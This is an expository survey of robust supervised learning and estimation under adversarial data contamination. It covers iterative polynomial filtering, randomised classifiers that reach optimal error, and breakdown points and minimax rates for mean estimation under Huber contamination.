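In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by removing suspicious points before the regression. They proved that a class with good low-degree approximations is learnable under nasty noise with error at most 2η + ε, where 2η is the limit for fixed classifiers and ε is a small excess. Researchers had widely believed that such approximations protected only against label noise.

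The filter has to ensure that p* isn't too large on the remaining data. On clean data, p* is close to +1 or −1 at most points, so the polynomial (p*)² − 1 is close to zero on average. The filter aims to keep its average small on the contaminated data too. Since the learner does not know p*, it applies the same requirement to every polynomial of degree at most 2ℓ that is close to zero on average under D:

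1. Draw a reference sample of unlabelled points from D.
2. List the conditions that define the relevant polynomials, namely a tiny average absolute value and a bounded average square on the reference sample. Discard any data point where one of these polynomials is extremely large.
3. Find the relevant polynomial with the largest average over the remaining data. If this average is small, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a cut-off that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least twice as often in the data as in the reference sample, plus a small margin. Remove the data points above the cut-off and return to step 3.

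Step 3 is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can solve it quickly even though it searches over infinitely many polynomials. The cut-off in step 4 always exists, because if the data exceeded every cut-off at most about twice as often as the reference sample, the polynomial's average over the data would be at most about twice its tiny reference average, and the filter would have stopped.

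Clean points exceed the cut-off about as often as reference points do. So if the filter removes 60 of 1,000 points, at most about 30 of those 60 should be clean. Over the whole run, the filter removes at most about as many clean points as false ones. Each pass removes at least one point, so the filter needs no more passes than there are points.

The error bound follows by counting. Suppose the adversary has replaced 100 of 1,000 examples, and the filter removes 30 of the false ones and at most about 30 clean ones. On the 70 false examples that remain, the average of (p*)² is at most about 1, so the average error of p* is at most about 2. The fitted rule makes at most half as many mistakes on the filtered data as the total error of p* there, which gives at most about 70 mistakes. It may also be wrong on the 30 clean examples that the filter removed and the 100 that the adversary replaced.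 The total is at most about 200 of the original 1,000, or 2η.

The table compares the resulting running times with those for adversarial label noise, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents. A polynomial threshold function outputs "yes" where a fixed polynomial is positive. A monotone rule's output never changes from "yes" to "no" when an input bit changes from 0 to 1.

| Class | Clean points | Label noise | Nasty noise |
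|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k half-spaces | normal | d^(log k/ε⁴) | d^(log k/ε⁸) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree k | normal | d^(k²/ε⁴) | d^(k²/ε⁸) |
| Monotone rules | uniform on bit strings | 2^(√d/ε²) | 2^(√d/ε⁸) |
| Circuits of depth t and size d | uniform on bit strings | d^((log d)^(t−1) · log(1/ε)) | d^((log d)^(t−1) · log(1/ε)) |

For a fixed ε, the running times for the two kinds of noise grow the same way with d and k. For intersections, the best earlier learner with error close to a multiple of η had error 4η + ε, and the exponent in its running time had k⁶ where the new learner's has log k. The new running times describe how the time grows but are not a practical guide, because the factor 1/ε⁸ in the exponent is 100 million at ε = 10%.

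Some of this running time may be unavoidable. The guarantee also covers the case where no rule in the class fits the clean labels perfectly, and the error is then at most 2η + ε above that of the best rule. When η = 0, this is the usual problem of adversarial label noise, so its lower bounds apply. For example, SQ algorithms need time about d^(√(log k)/ε) for intersections of k half-spaces. For some classes, randomised classifiers can reduce the 2η to η in polynomial time, as the next section explains.

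### When planted points outnumber clean ones

Klivans and colleagues also define *heavy contamination*, a model in which most of the sample may be false. The adversary sees m clean examples and can add any others, as long as the final sample has at most Qm examples. With Q = 10, it can add nine false examples for every clean one. It cannot remove clean examples, and the learner must still return a single rule.

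No learner can do this well against every adversary, so the guarantee depends on how well the best rule in the class fits the whole sample. If that rule makes K mistakes on a sample containing m clean examples, the learner's error on clean data is at most K/m + ε. For example, if some rule makes 200 mistakes on a sample of 1,000 clean examples and 9,000 added ones, the learner's error is at most 20% + ε. If the adversary instead adds a copy of every clean example with the opposite label, every rule makes at least 1,000 mistakes, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The guarantee is most useful when the added data come from unfamiliar sources but mostly have correct labels.

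No learner can improve on the benchmark K/m by more than a factor of two for a class that contains some rule and its opposite. With Q = 2, the adversary can add as many examples as there are clean ones, all drawn from D and labelled by the opposite rule. The sample then has the same distribution whichever rule is true, so when one of the two rules is true, the learner has an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. Each rule is wrong on exactly half the sample, so K/m is 1. Klivans and colleagues prove that no guarantee below K/m is possible for the class of all labellings of a finite set.

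The learner runs the same filter, with the factor of two in step 4 replaced by 2Q/ε so that it removes very few clean points. But an ordinary approximation p* is no longer enough, because the filter limits the size of p* on planted points without ensuring that its sign agrees with the true rule. Sign disagreements cause at most about one mistake per planted point, which is tolerable only if such points are scarce.

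The method therefore needs *sandwiching polynomials*, which are two low-degree polynomials, one that is never above the rule and one that is never below it. The gap between them is a polynomial that is small on average under D, so the filter keeps it small on the remaining data. Since the rule always lies between the two polynomials, both are then close to it on the planted points as well.

Monotone rules show that this stronger condition matters. Suppose the true rule is either "always yes" or "always no", and the adversary doubles the sample by adding random points with the opposite label. A monotone rule can fit any labels unless the sample contains two comparable strings, meaning that one has a 1 everywhere the other does. With 100 bits and 20,000 examples, the chance of any comparable pair is about 1 in 8,000. Some monotone rule therefore almost always fits the whole sample, so K is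 zero and the learner must have error at most ε. No learner can achieve this for both true rules, because they produce the same data. Any learner therefore needs a number of examples exponential in d, whereas under nasty noise the running time is exponential only in about √d.

Sandwiching usually requires polynomials of higher degree than ordinary approximation does. For intersections of k half-spaces, the running time under heavy contamination was d^(k⁶) for fixed Q and ε, compared with d^(log k) under nasty noise. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, reduced the exponent from k⁶ to about k³ for normally distributed points. For arbitrary combinations of k half-spaces, they reduced the degree from exponential in k to about k⁵.

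### Half-spaces on strings of bits

Localisation fails when the points are strings of bits. If each bit is coded as +1 or −1 and the true rule is "yes if the first bit is +1", every point is at distance exactly 1 from the boundary. A narrow band around the boundary therefore contains no points for the learner to use. Polynomial regression still works, but takes about d^(1/ε²) time.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave the first learner for this problem that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*. Their algorithm relies on the fact that every half-space on bit strings is close to one of two types. Either a few bits decide the label, or a few bits have large weights and many others have small weights of similar size. In the second case, the sum of the light bits behaves like normally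 distributed noise.

The learner first finds the most influential, or heavy, bits. It then tries both types and keeps the rule that works better. To learn the weights of the heavy bits, it uses so few examples that probably none are corrupt, much as Kearns and Li waited for a clean sample. A small sample is enough because the number of heavy bits does not depend on d. Once the heavy weights are fixed, the light bits spread the points out enough for the learner to fit the remaining weights with a convex loss.

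The drawback is a weak error guarantee of η^c + ε for some constant c. For label noise, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove it with c = 1/25, which they think could be improved. At a corruption rate of η = 1%, the bound is about 83%, ignoring constants, which is worse than random guessing. A bound of 10% would require η = 10⁻²⁵.

### Constant corruption rates with a margin

All the results so far require η to shrink with the target error. Shen later found a polynomial-time learner that tolerates a constant rate of malicious noise, however small the target error. It requires a margin of order log(1/ε)/√d between the clean points and the boundary. The clean points must also come from a mixture of log-concave distributions in which nearly every point has plenty of others at a similar distance from the boundary.

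This does not contradict the limit of η/(1 − η), because the proof of that limit relies on a rare point where the adversary can outvote the clean examples, and Shen's assumption excludes such points. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) proves that a margin alone would not be enough. Without the requirement that points have plenty of neighbours, even a randomised classifier cannot guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)) on such mixtures.

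The assumption about the distribution also affects which algorithms work. Shen's method reweights the points so that their variance is small in every direction, then minimises a hinge loss. For half-spaces with margin γ on arbitrary distributions, Long and Servedio prove in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* that no method that minimises a convex substitute for the error rate can tolerate malicious noise above order εγ. They give a different kind of algorithm that raises the tolerable noise rate by a factor of √(log(1/γ)).

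The constant in Shen's theorem is 2⁻³², or about one false example in four billion. Li partly explains why it is so small with an attack on the reweighting step. Suppose η = 1%, the clean points have standard deviation σ, and small clusters of clean points lie 10σ from the centre. The adversary places its false examples inside these clusters, where their positions look just like those of clean points. They add only 1% × (10σ)² = σ² to the variance, which the method allows. But their pull on the fitted boundary is proportional to distance, so it is 1% × 10σ = 0.1σ. In general, the pull is of order √η instead of η.

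Also checking the average fourth power of the distances would reveal these points, because they add 100σ⁴ to it. Li shows that checking powers up to 2t reduces the pull to order η^(1−1/(2t)), but the running time grows as n^t, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The tolerable rate rises with t but stays well below one half. By a related argument, the method must either check powers up to order log(1/ε) or require a margin that grows as the target error shrinks. These barriers apply only to learners that use the clean distribution solely through such averages, so other algorithms might avoid them.

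### What the learner must know about the clean points

Iterative filtering needs a reference sample from the clean distribution. The sample does not lower the error limits, but it makes it possible to reach a limit faster. Klivans and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can handle a broad family of distributions without such a sample, as is already possible for several problems with label noise. The clean distribution must also be *hypercontractive*, meaning that no low-degree polynomial gets much of its average from rare, extreme values. Normal and other log-concave distributions meet this condition, as do strings of independent bits, but data with very heavy tails, such as incomes, may not.

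If the reference sample comes from a distribution within total variation distance τ of D, the error bound grows by at most 3τ. Counting the mismatch as extra corruption raises the bound on the reference distribution from 2η + ε to 2(η + τ) + ε, and going back to D adds at most another τ. With η = 10% and τ = 5%, the bound rises from 20% to 35%, ignoring ε.

*Tolerant testable learning* uses the data to check the distributional assumption. An ordinary testable learner may reject the data after the slightest departure from the assumed distribution, but a tolerant one must accept if the points come from a distribution within τ of it. When it accepts, its error must be at most OPT + τ + ε. Klivans and colleagues build such a learner for classes with sandwiching polynomials in their 2025 work on filtering. The learner runs the filter and rejects if more than a fraction τ + ε/2 of the data is removed.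 The filter removes few points when the data are close enough to the assumed distribution, and whenever it removes few, the rest are regular enough for polynomial regression to work.

This gave the first testable learner with error close to OPT for half-spaces on any fixed log-concave distribution, although the degree of its polynomials grows exponentially with a power of 1/ε. Data with wrong labels can still pass the test, because an adversary that changes only labels leaves the points distributed as the learner assumes. OPT is measured against the labels in the data, including any the adversary changed.

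## Randomised classifiers and the lowest possible error

The lower bounds for fixed classifiers rely on one disputed point v. Labelling v by a fair coin toss halves the worst-case error, to η under nasty noise and η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise. Any other odds give a larger worst-case error. Under nasty noise, for example, answering "yes" with probability q gives an error of 2ηq if the correct label is "no" and 2η(1 − q) if it is "yes", and the larger of the two is smallest at q = 1/2.

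The coin lowers the worst-case error from 2η to η. A fixed label has no error under one truth and an error of 2η under the other, while the coin has an expected error of η under both. The coin gives the learner no new information, and if both truths were equally likely, a fixed label would do just as well on average.

These figures are lower bounds on the error of any learner. Matching them takes more than tossing a coin at every point, which gives an error of 50%. The learner has to work out which points are in dispute, although it may have seen most of them once or never, and choose suitable odds where the adversary has split the labels unevenly.

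### From 6/7 to one half

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied this problem for malicious noise in 1999. According to Blanc, they found that no learner can have an error below half the fixed-classifier limit. A learner can approach half the limit by memorising labels, but only with more examples than there are possible points, which for strings of 100 bits means more than 2¹⁰⁰. They also gave a method that reaches 6/7 of the limit with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension V. At η = 10%, the best achievable error with a reasonable sample is therefore between 5.6% and 9.5%, compared with 11.1% for a fixed classifier. Nobody knew how to run the 6/7 method efficiently, even with an ERM oracle.

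For nasty noise, the best possible error was known only to lie between η and 2η. In April 2026 Blanc settled both cases, along with adversarial label noise. The table gives the limits at η = 5%, without the excess error ε. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Adversary | Best fixed classifier | Best randomised classifier | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 5.3% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 2.6% | V/ε² |
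| Nasty noise, any distribution | 2η = 10% | 3η/2 = 7.5% | V/ε² |
| Nasty noise, known distribution | 2η = 10% | η = 5% | V/ε² |
| Adversarial label noise | 2η = 10% | η = 5% | V/ε⁴ |

As with ERM, a slightly weaker guarantee needs far less data. About V/ε examples are enough to reach an error of 0.51η/(1 − η) + ε under malicious noise.

### The learner for malicious noise

The learner does not know which examples are false, so it treats every rule c in the class as possibly the true one. It looks for a single classifier such that, for every c, the expected number of mistakes on the examples that agree with c is at most half the number of examples that contradict c.

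Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are false. At most 100 examples then contradict the true rule, so the requirement allows the classifier at most 50 mistakes on the examples that agree with the rule. All 900 clean examples agree with it, so the error on clean data is at most 50/900, or 5.6%, which is the lowest possible. The learner does not need to know η, because the requirement depends only on the sample.

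Blanc writes the requirement as a loss, with labels y coded as +1 and −1 and h(x) defined as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The average of c(x)y(2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y over the sample must be at most zero. In the sum, an example whose label agrees with c adds four times the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, and an example whose label contradicts c subtracts 2.

This loss is linear in both h and c, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The theorem reduces finding one classifier that works for every candidate to an easier task. If, for any mixture of candidates announced in advance, the learner can find a classifier whose average loss over the mixture is at most zero, then some single classifier has loss at most zero for every candidate.

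For an announced mixture, the learner can treat each point separately. Suppose a share p of the mixture labels the point "yes", and the classifier answers "yes" with probability q. If the observed label is "yes", the requirement becomes p(1 − q) ≤ (1 − p)/2. If it is "no", the requirement becomes (1 − p)q ≤ p/2. A value of q that satisfies both inequalities works for either label. At p = 50%, the only solution is q = 50%. At p = 60%, q must lie between 66.7% and 75%.

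When p = 60%, picking one rule at random from the mixture would give q = 60%, which is too low, and taking the majority vote of the whole mixture would give q = 100%, which is too high. A majority vote among seven randomly drawn rules gives 71%, but q then changes slightly too quickly with p near an even split. With five rules, it would change too slowly. Blanc therefore uses the seven-rule vote with probability 16/19 and a single random rule otherwise, which gives 69% at p = 60% and satisfies both inequalities for every p. Because seven is a constant, these votes have a VC dimension of order V, which keeps the sample small.

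With an ERM oracle, the learner can find the classifier quickly:

1. Start with a mixture that contains any one rule.
2. Build the classifier from the current mixture, as above.
3. Find the candidate with the largest loss. This is the rule with the fewest weighted mistakes on the sample, where an example counts from 1, if the classifier is sure to get it right, up to 3, if it is sure to get it wrong.
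4. If that loss is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, shift some of the mixture's weight to that candidate and return to step 2.

The procedure takes on the order of 1/ε rounds to stop. Blanc proves this by showing that the procedure is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard convex optimisation method.

### Why nasty noise costs more

The same learner achieves an error of 3η/2 under nasty noise. If the adversary replaces 100 of 1,000 clean examples, the classifier still makes at most 50 mistakes on the 900 that remain. It may also be wrong on all 100 that the adversary removed, for a total of at most 150 mistakes on the original 1,000.

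A learner that must work for every distribution cannot avoid this extra error. Suppose η = 10%, and D gives about 10% probability to a point r, 10% to a point w and the remaining 80% to 1,000 ordinary points, split equally. The class allows every labelling of these points. The adversary removes almost all copies of w, leaving it as rare as an ordinary point and with the wrong label. It replaces the removed copies with falsely labelled copies of r, until both labels are equally common there. The learner can toss a coin at r, which gives 5% error. But it cannot tell w from the 1,000 ordinary points, so its best option is to trust the labels of them all, which adds 10% error at w. The total is 15%, or 3η/2. In general, the lower bound falls short of 3η/2 by a term of order 1/V, so it is tight for classes with a large VC dimension. Above η = 1/3, no learner can guarantee a lower error than it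 would get by tossing a coin at every point.

This also answers a question from Blanc and colleagues. The conversion from malicious to nasty noise described earlier turns an error of τ into about τ(1 − η) + η, and they had asked whether it could add less error. Applied to the best malicious-noise learner, the conversion gives exactly 3η/2, so the added error cannot be smaller.

A learner that knows D would notice that w should make up a tenth of the data and has almost vanished. It could then toss a coin at w as well as at r and incur 5% error at each, for a total of η. Knowing D therefore lowers the limit for randomised classifiers from 3η/2 to η. About V/ε⁴ unlabelled points are enough to replace a full description of D, provided they come from a source the adversary cannot tamper with.

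Blanc reaches η in general by estimating, for each candidate c, how much of the sample the adversary must have changed if c were the true rule. Suppose c contradicts 5% of the labels, and some group of points whose labels all agree with c makes up 13% of the sample but only 8% of D. If c is the true rule, the adversary must have produced both the contradictions and the surplus of about 5%, which together make up about 10% of the data. The estimate for c is the largest such figure over a suitable family of groups.

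The learner then looks for a classifier whose error against each candidate is at most the estimate for that candidate. For the true rule, the estimate exceeds η by at most a small sampling error, so the classifier's true error is at most about η. Such a classifier exists by another minimax argument. Blanc finds it by exhaustive search and leaves open whether it could be found efficiently with an ERM oracle.

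### Label noise, multiaccuracy and calibration

When the adversary can change only labels, the points still follow D and the requirement is simpler. For every candidate c, the classifier must disagree with c at most ε more often than the observed labels do. The observed labels disagree with the true rule a fraction η of the time, so the error is at most η + ε. In the earlier example, a region contains 400 of the 1,000 examples, and half of those 400 have flipped labels. A learner that predicts by coin toss throughout the region has an error of 20%, which equals η, whereas one that makes the wrong fixed choice has an error of 40%.

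Researchers in algorithmic fairness had studied this requirement under the name *multiaccuracy*. A predictor h is multiaccurate for a class if the average of c(x)(y − h(x)) is at most a small tolerance for every c in the class. If the class includes functions that mark protected groups, the average prediction for each group must be close to the group's actual average, though the match can be looser for small groups. Blanc proves that a classifier satisfies the label-noise requirement with excess ε exactly when it is multiaccurate with tolerance 2ε. Methods developed for fairness can therefore produce learners with optimal error under label noise.

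Malicious and nasty noise require a second property, *calibration*. A predictor is calibrated if, among the points to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes", about 70% are labelled "yes". Adjusting the probabilities of any predictor that is multiaccurate and calibrated on the sample gives a learner with error η/(2(1 − η)) or 3η/2. The adjustment is similar to the way the seven-rule vote turns 60% into 69%. This approach needs more data and more ERM calls than the direct method.

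### Why the rules must come from outside the class

For fixed classifiers, ERM is optimal under all these kinds of noise, and it always returns a rule from the class. Blanc shows that the natural randomised counterpart, which picks a rule from the class at random for each prediction, cannot reach the new limits, even for a class with V = 1.

In one example, the class contains ten rules for ten items, and each rule labels a different item "yes" and the other nine "no". The learner sees all ten items equally often, always labelled "no". Under malicious noise at η = 10%, any of the ten rules could be true, because the clean data may contain only the nine items that the true rule labels "no", while the adversary inserts the tenth with a false "no". Any mixture of the ten rules gives at least one of them a weight of at most 10%. If that rule is the true one, each of the others is wrong on a ninth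 of the clean data, so the mixture's error is at least 90% × 1/9 = 10%, which is above the limit of 5.6%. The rule "always no" would make no mistakes here, but it is not in the class. A majority vote of three different rules produces it, because no item gets more than one "yes" vote.

ERM suits every kind of noise, but no single randomised learner can meet the optimal guarantees for both malicious noise and adversarial label noise. Suppose that 20% of the sample is a point v labelled "yes", 10% is v labelled "no", and the rest is a point on which all rules agree. These data could come from malicious noise at η = 10% when the correct label of v is "yes". To meet the optimal guarantee, the learner must then answer "yes" at v at least 75% of the time. The same data could come from adversarial label noise at η = 20% when the correct label is "no", and then the learner may answer "yes" at most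 two-thirds of the time. But Blanc's malicious-noise learner has error at most 3η/2 + ε under label noise, so it improves on fixed classifiers under all three kinds of noise.

### Reaching η efficiently

In September 2026 Klivans and colleagues solved the problem Blanc had left open. Given an ERM oracle and clean unlabelled points, their algorithm reaches error η + ε under nasty noise in polynomial time. It replaces the exhaustive search with *online optimisation*, in which an algorithm makes a series of choices and learns each one's score only after making it.

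1. Keep a mixture of rules from the class, and build a classifier from majority votes of about 64/ε² rules drawn from it.
2. Score each candidate c by the classifier's error against c, minus the amount of corruption that c would imply. To calculate the second part, use one group of suspicious points derived from the current mixture instead of searching over all groups.
3. With one ERM call, find a rule that has scored highly over the rounds so far, and shift some of the mixture's weight to it.
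4. After the last round, label each new point with the classifier from a randomly chosen round.

Blanc's analysis implies that the current mixture's average score is close to zero or below in every round. Online optimisation guarantees that, over many rounds, no single rule can have an average score much higher than the mixtures'. This includes the true rule, although the algorithm never identifies it. The classifiers' average error against the true rule therefore exceeds η by at most ε. The algorithm runs for (300/ε)⁴ rounds, or 81 trillion at ε = 10%, so the result settles what is possible in polynomial time but does not give a usable program.

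An ERM oracle is computationally infeasible for classes such as half-spaces, so Klivans and colleagues also give a version without one. It applies to classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well in squared error, on the same hypercontractive distributions as the iterative polynomial filtering described earlier. A polynomial replaces the mixture of rules, and a small adjustment of its coefficients replaces each ERM call. Filtering the data once at the start does not give a sharp enough bound, so the algorithm filters again in each round, with weights that depend on the current polynomial. Removals of clean points do not build up over the rounds, because the original filter's balance between false and clean removals still holds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed the proof for this weighted filter, and Klivans and colleagues checked it.

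This gave the first efficient learner with error η + ε, even for a single half-space on normally distributed points. Earlier efficient learners for that case all had an error of at least 2η. The new learner takes time about d^(1/ε²) for a single half-space and about d^(log k/ε²) for intersections of k half-spaces. For intersections, the earlier filtering method took about d^(log k/ε⁸) and only reached an error of 2η. At ε = 10%, the factor multiplying log k in the exponent falls from 100 million to 100.

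#### From label noise to contamination

For adversarial label noise, polynomial regression needs only a weaker approximation, measured by average absolute error. When the points are normally distributed or uniform on bit strings, earlier lower bounds show that every natural class with an efficient statistical query (SQ) learner under label noise has such approximations. Klivans and colleagues prove that these approximations are also enough for learning under nasty noise.

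The proof starts from a polynomial that approximates the true rule in this weaker sense and replaces it with its sign, which is a polynomial threshold function. The sign differs from the true rule on only a small fraction of points, so the learner can treat those points as extra corruption. Polynomial threshold functions have good approximations in squared error on both distributions, so the main algorithm applies. For bit strings, this last step uses a theorem from OpenAI's 2026 release of mathematical papers.

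On these two distributions, a class that efficient SQ algorithms can learn with false labels can also be learned efficiently when the adversary replaces whole examples, but the polynomial has a much higher degree. If degree ℓ is enough for label noise, the new method uses a degree of order ℓ²/ε⁴, so a degree of 10 becomes about a million at ε = 10%. The better running times for half-spaces and their intersections come from a separate argument, based on how rarely their labels change when a point moves slightly.

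### When the user needs one label

A randomised classifier could approve a loan application and reject an identical one the next day, which a bank would find hard to defend. Blanc argues that probabilities are often more useful than bare labels, as in weather forecasts. In a clinic, a probability near 50% could prompt another test. But the best classifiers for malicious noise distort the probabilities, so a figure of 69% does not mean that 69% of such patients have the disorder.

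The learner can avoid the problem by tossing all the coins in advance if no single point has much probability under D. If p is the largest probability of any point, Blanc shows that this adds at most order √(p ln(1/δ)) to the error, with probability at least 1 − δ. For p = one in a million and δ = 1%, this is about 0.2 percentage points, ignoring constants. The learner can generate the tosses when needed from a short random seed and a formula, so it does not have to store one for every possible point.

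Klivans and colleagues use a coarser method for normal and other log-concave distributions. They cut the space into thin slabs along one coordinate, each with probability at most ε²/(2 ln(2/δ)), and choose one of the learned rules at random for each slab. At ε = 10% and δ = 1%, each slab holds less than a thousandth of the probability. This gives a fixed classifier with error at most η + ε, half the classical limit. A similar method works for uniformly random bit strings, grouped by their first few bits. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a slab's edge may still get different answers, only because each slab's rule was chosen at random.

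Neither method helps at a single point with a large probability, such as a form that a fifth of applicants fill in identically.

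## Breakdown points and the best possible estimate under Huber contamination

Corrupted data can move an estimate of a mean by any amount, so statisticians first asked how much corruption an estimator can tolerate. An estimator's *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, credit Frank Hampel with making the idea precise in 1971.

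The mean of n readings has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one bad reading can move it arbitrarily far. A trimmed mean that discards the 100 lowest and 100 highest of 1,000 readings withstands 100 outliers, because any that survive the trimming lie within the range of the clean readings. With 101 huge outliers, one survives, so the breakdown point is 10.1%. The median of 1,001 readings is the 501st in order. If the adversary replaces 500 of them with huge values, the 501st is still a clean reading, so the adversary needs 501 outliers, or just over half.

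One half is the highest possible breakdown point for a translation-equivariant estimator, meaning one whose estimate shifts by the same amount as the data when every data point shifts equally. When half the sample is corrupted, the learner cannot tell which half is genuine. The limit does not apply to all estimators, since one that always returns zero never breaks down.

### A high breakdown point with a large error

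The median can be inaccurate at corruption rates far below one half. Suppose that of 950 clean readings, 456 are −10, 38 are 0 and 456 are +10. Their mean and median are both 0. The adversary adds 50 readings of +10, so η = 5%. Only 494 of the 1,000 readings are now 0 or lower, so the median jumps to +10.

Discarding 100 readings at each end leaves 356 readings of −10, 38 of 0 and 406 of +10, so the trimmed mean is 0.625. Its breakdown point is about a fifth of the median's, but its error here is only one-sixteenth as large.

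The breakdown point shows only whether the error is finite. The *maximum bias* is more informative because it is the largest error an adversary can cause at a given η when the sample is unlimited. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) defines a breakdown point for each distance δ as the smallest η at which contamination has a real chance of moving the estimate by more than δ. In the example, the median's breakdown point for δ = 5 is at most 5%, even though its ordinary breakdown point is 50%.

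### The error that no estimator can avoid

Suppose the clean distribution is either P₁ or P₂. Under Huber contamination, the adversary can hide which one it is if there are distributions Q₁ and Q₂ such that (1 − η)P₁ + ηQ₁ = (1 − η)P₂ + ηQ₂.

At every point, such a mixture needs at least 1 − η times the larger of the two probabilities. The sum of the larger probability over all points is 1 plus the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂. Since the mixture's total probability is 1, it exists exactly when (1 − η)(1 + distance) is at most 1, which means the distance is at most η/(1 − η). The adversary then adds outliers wherever the rival distribution has the higher probability, and any leftover probability can go anywhere.

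If the means of P₁ and P₂ are Δ apart, every estimator has an error of at least Δ/2 for at least one of them, however large the sample. Choosing at random between the two answers helped classifiers, but it does not help here, because an estimator can output the midpoint, which is Δ/2 from both means.

The ratio η/(1 − η) is also the error limit for fixed classifiers under malicious noise, for the same reason. The proof of that limit uses two possible true labellings, which give distributions of labelled examples whose total variation distance is the probability of the point they label differently. An adversary that can also remove clean data can make P₁ and P₂ indistinguishable when their distance is as large as 2η, because it can turn both into the distribution halfway between them.

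Chen and colleagues combine this argument with ordinary sampling error to prove a general lower bound. Up to a constant, the worst-case error is at least the larger of the error on clean data and the largest gap that contamination can make undetectable.

In a companion work, *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015), the same three authors construct estimators that match the bound when the error is the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. The estimators compare candidate distributions in pairs. To choose between normal distributions with means 0 and 1, for example, the learner counts the readings above 0.5. The expected share is about 31% if the mean is 0 and 69% if it is 1, and outliers at η = 5% can shift it by only a few percentage points. The usual likelihood ratio test multiplies a factor for each reading, so a single extreme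 outlier can decide the result. The pairwise method does not require knowledge of η.

### How the limit depends on the clean data

Suppose the clean readings are normal with variance 1. Two such distributions whose means differ by Δ have a total variation distance of about 0.4Δ when Δ is small. Setting this distance equal to η/(1 − η) shows that contamination can hide a gap of about 2.5η between the means, which makes an error of about 1.25η unavoidable. At η = 5%, the exact error is 0.066.

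With an unlimited sample, the median attains this limit exactly. Its error is largest when all the outliers are on one side, say above. If clean readings have mean 0, the median then equals the value x where (1 − η)Φ(x) = 1/2, and Φ(x) is the probability that a clean reading falls below x. The largest hidden gap Δ satisfies the same equation with x = Δ/2.

The unavoidable error is larger if the learner knows only that the data are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, up to constants. The top 1% of a standard normal distribution averages about 2.67. Moving that 1% to its mirror image at the bottom lowers the mean by about 0.053 and keeps the distribution sub-Gaussian. At η = 1%, the adversary can hide this change, which forces an error of 0.027, about twice the figure for normal data. In general, the top fraction η of a normal distribution lies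 about √(2 log(1/η)) from the centre, so the unavoidable error is of order η√log(1/η).

If the learner knows only that the variance is at most 1, the lower bound on the error is much higher. Let P₁ always produce 0, and let P₂ produce 1/√η with probability η and 0 otherwise. P₂ has variance 1 − η and mean η × 1/√η = √η, and its total variation distance from P₁ is η. The adversary can therefore make P₁ and P₂ indistinguishable and, because their means differ by √η, force an error of at least √η/2 on one of them. At η = 1%, the rare value is 10, and a sample with 99% zeros and 1% tens could be clean data from P₂, whose mean is 0.1, or contaminated data from P₁, whose mean is 0.

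The trimmed mean matches this limit up to a constant. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction η of clean readings lie more than 1/√η from the mean. If the learner trims somewhat more than a fraction η at each end, the remaining outliers lie within order 1/√η of the mean, so they move the average by at most order η × 1/√η = √η. Discarding clean readings from the tails adds an error of the same order.

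| Clean data | Unavoidable error | At η = 1% | At η = 0.01% | Matched by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | η | 0.01 | 0.0001 | median |
| Sub-Gaussian | η√log(1/η) | 0.02 | 0.0003 | trimmed mean |
| Variance at most 1 | √η | 0.1 | 0.01 | trimmed mean |

The figures in the table omit constants. In intermediate cases, where the average p-th power of the readings is bounded, the rare value can be as large as η^(−1/p), which forces an error of order η^(1−1/p). Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) prove a lower bound of this form in *Robust dimension-free estimation of simple random tensors*. For example, a bound on the average fourth power lowers the figure at η = 1% from 0.1 to about 0.03.

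### Many coordinates

Chen and colleagues prove that when each clean point has d independent normal coordinates with variance 1, the smallest squared error any estimator can guarantee is of order d/n + η². The first term is the usual sampling error. The second is the error that contamination causes in one dimension, and it does not grow with d.

Contamination therefore adds little to the best estimator's error until η² exceeds d/n, or equivalently until the number of outliers exceeds √(nd). Ignoring constants, this threshold is about 100,000 outliers for a million points with 10,000 coordinates each.

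The obvious estimator, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, does much worse. At η = 1%, the adversary can put every outlier at a point whose coordinates are all huge, which raises each coordinate's median by about 0.0127. With d = 10,000, these errors combine to a straight-line distance of 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27, which more data will not reduce. The best possible bias is of order 0.01. Although the coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of one half, its bias grows as η√d, so it can tolerate only about √n outliers, or 1,000 in a sample of a million, before contamination causes more error than sampling does.

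Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order η√d.

### Tukey's halfspace depth

The coordinate-wise median takes medians only along the coordinate axes, so it can be far from the median in other directions. In the example, its error points along the diagonal, the direction in which every coordinate increases equally. Along that line, the clean points follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the estimate lies 1.27 above their centre. Only about 11% of the data lie beyond the estimate, whereas about half would lie beyond a median.

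John Tukey's *halfspace depth* measures how central a point is in every direction. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on either side of any flat boundary through it. The coordinate-wise median in the example has a depth of at most about 11%. The true mean has a depth of at least 49.5%, because every flat boundary through it has half the clean data on each side. The *Tukey median* is the deepest point, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

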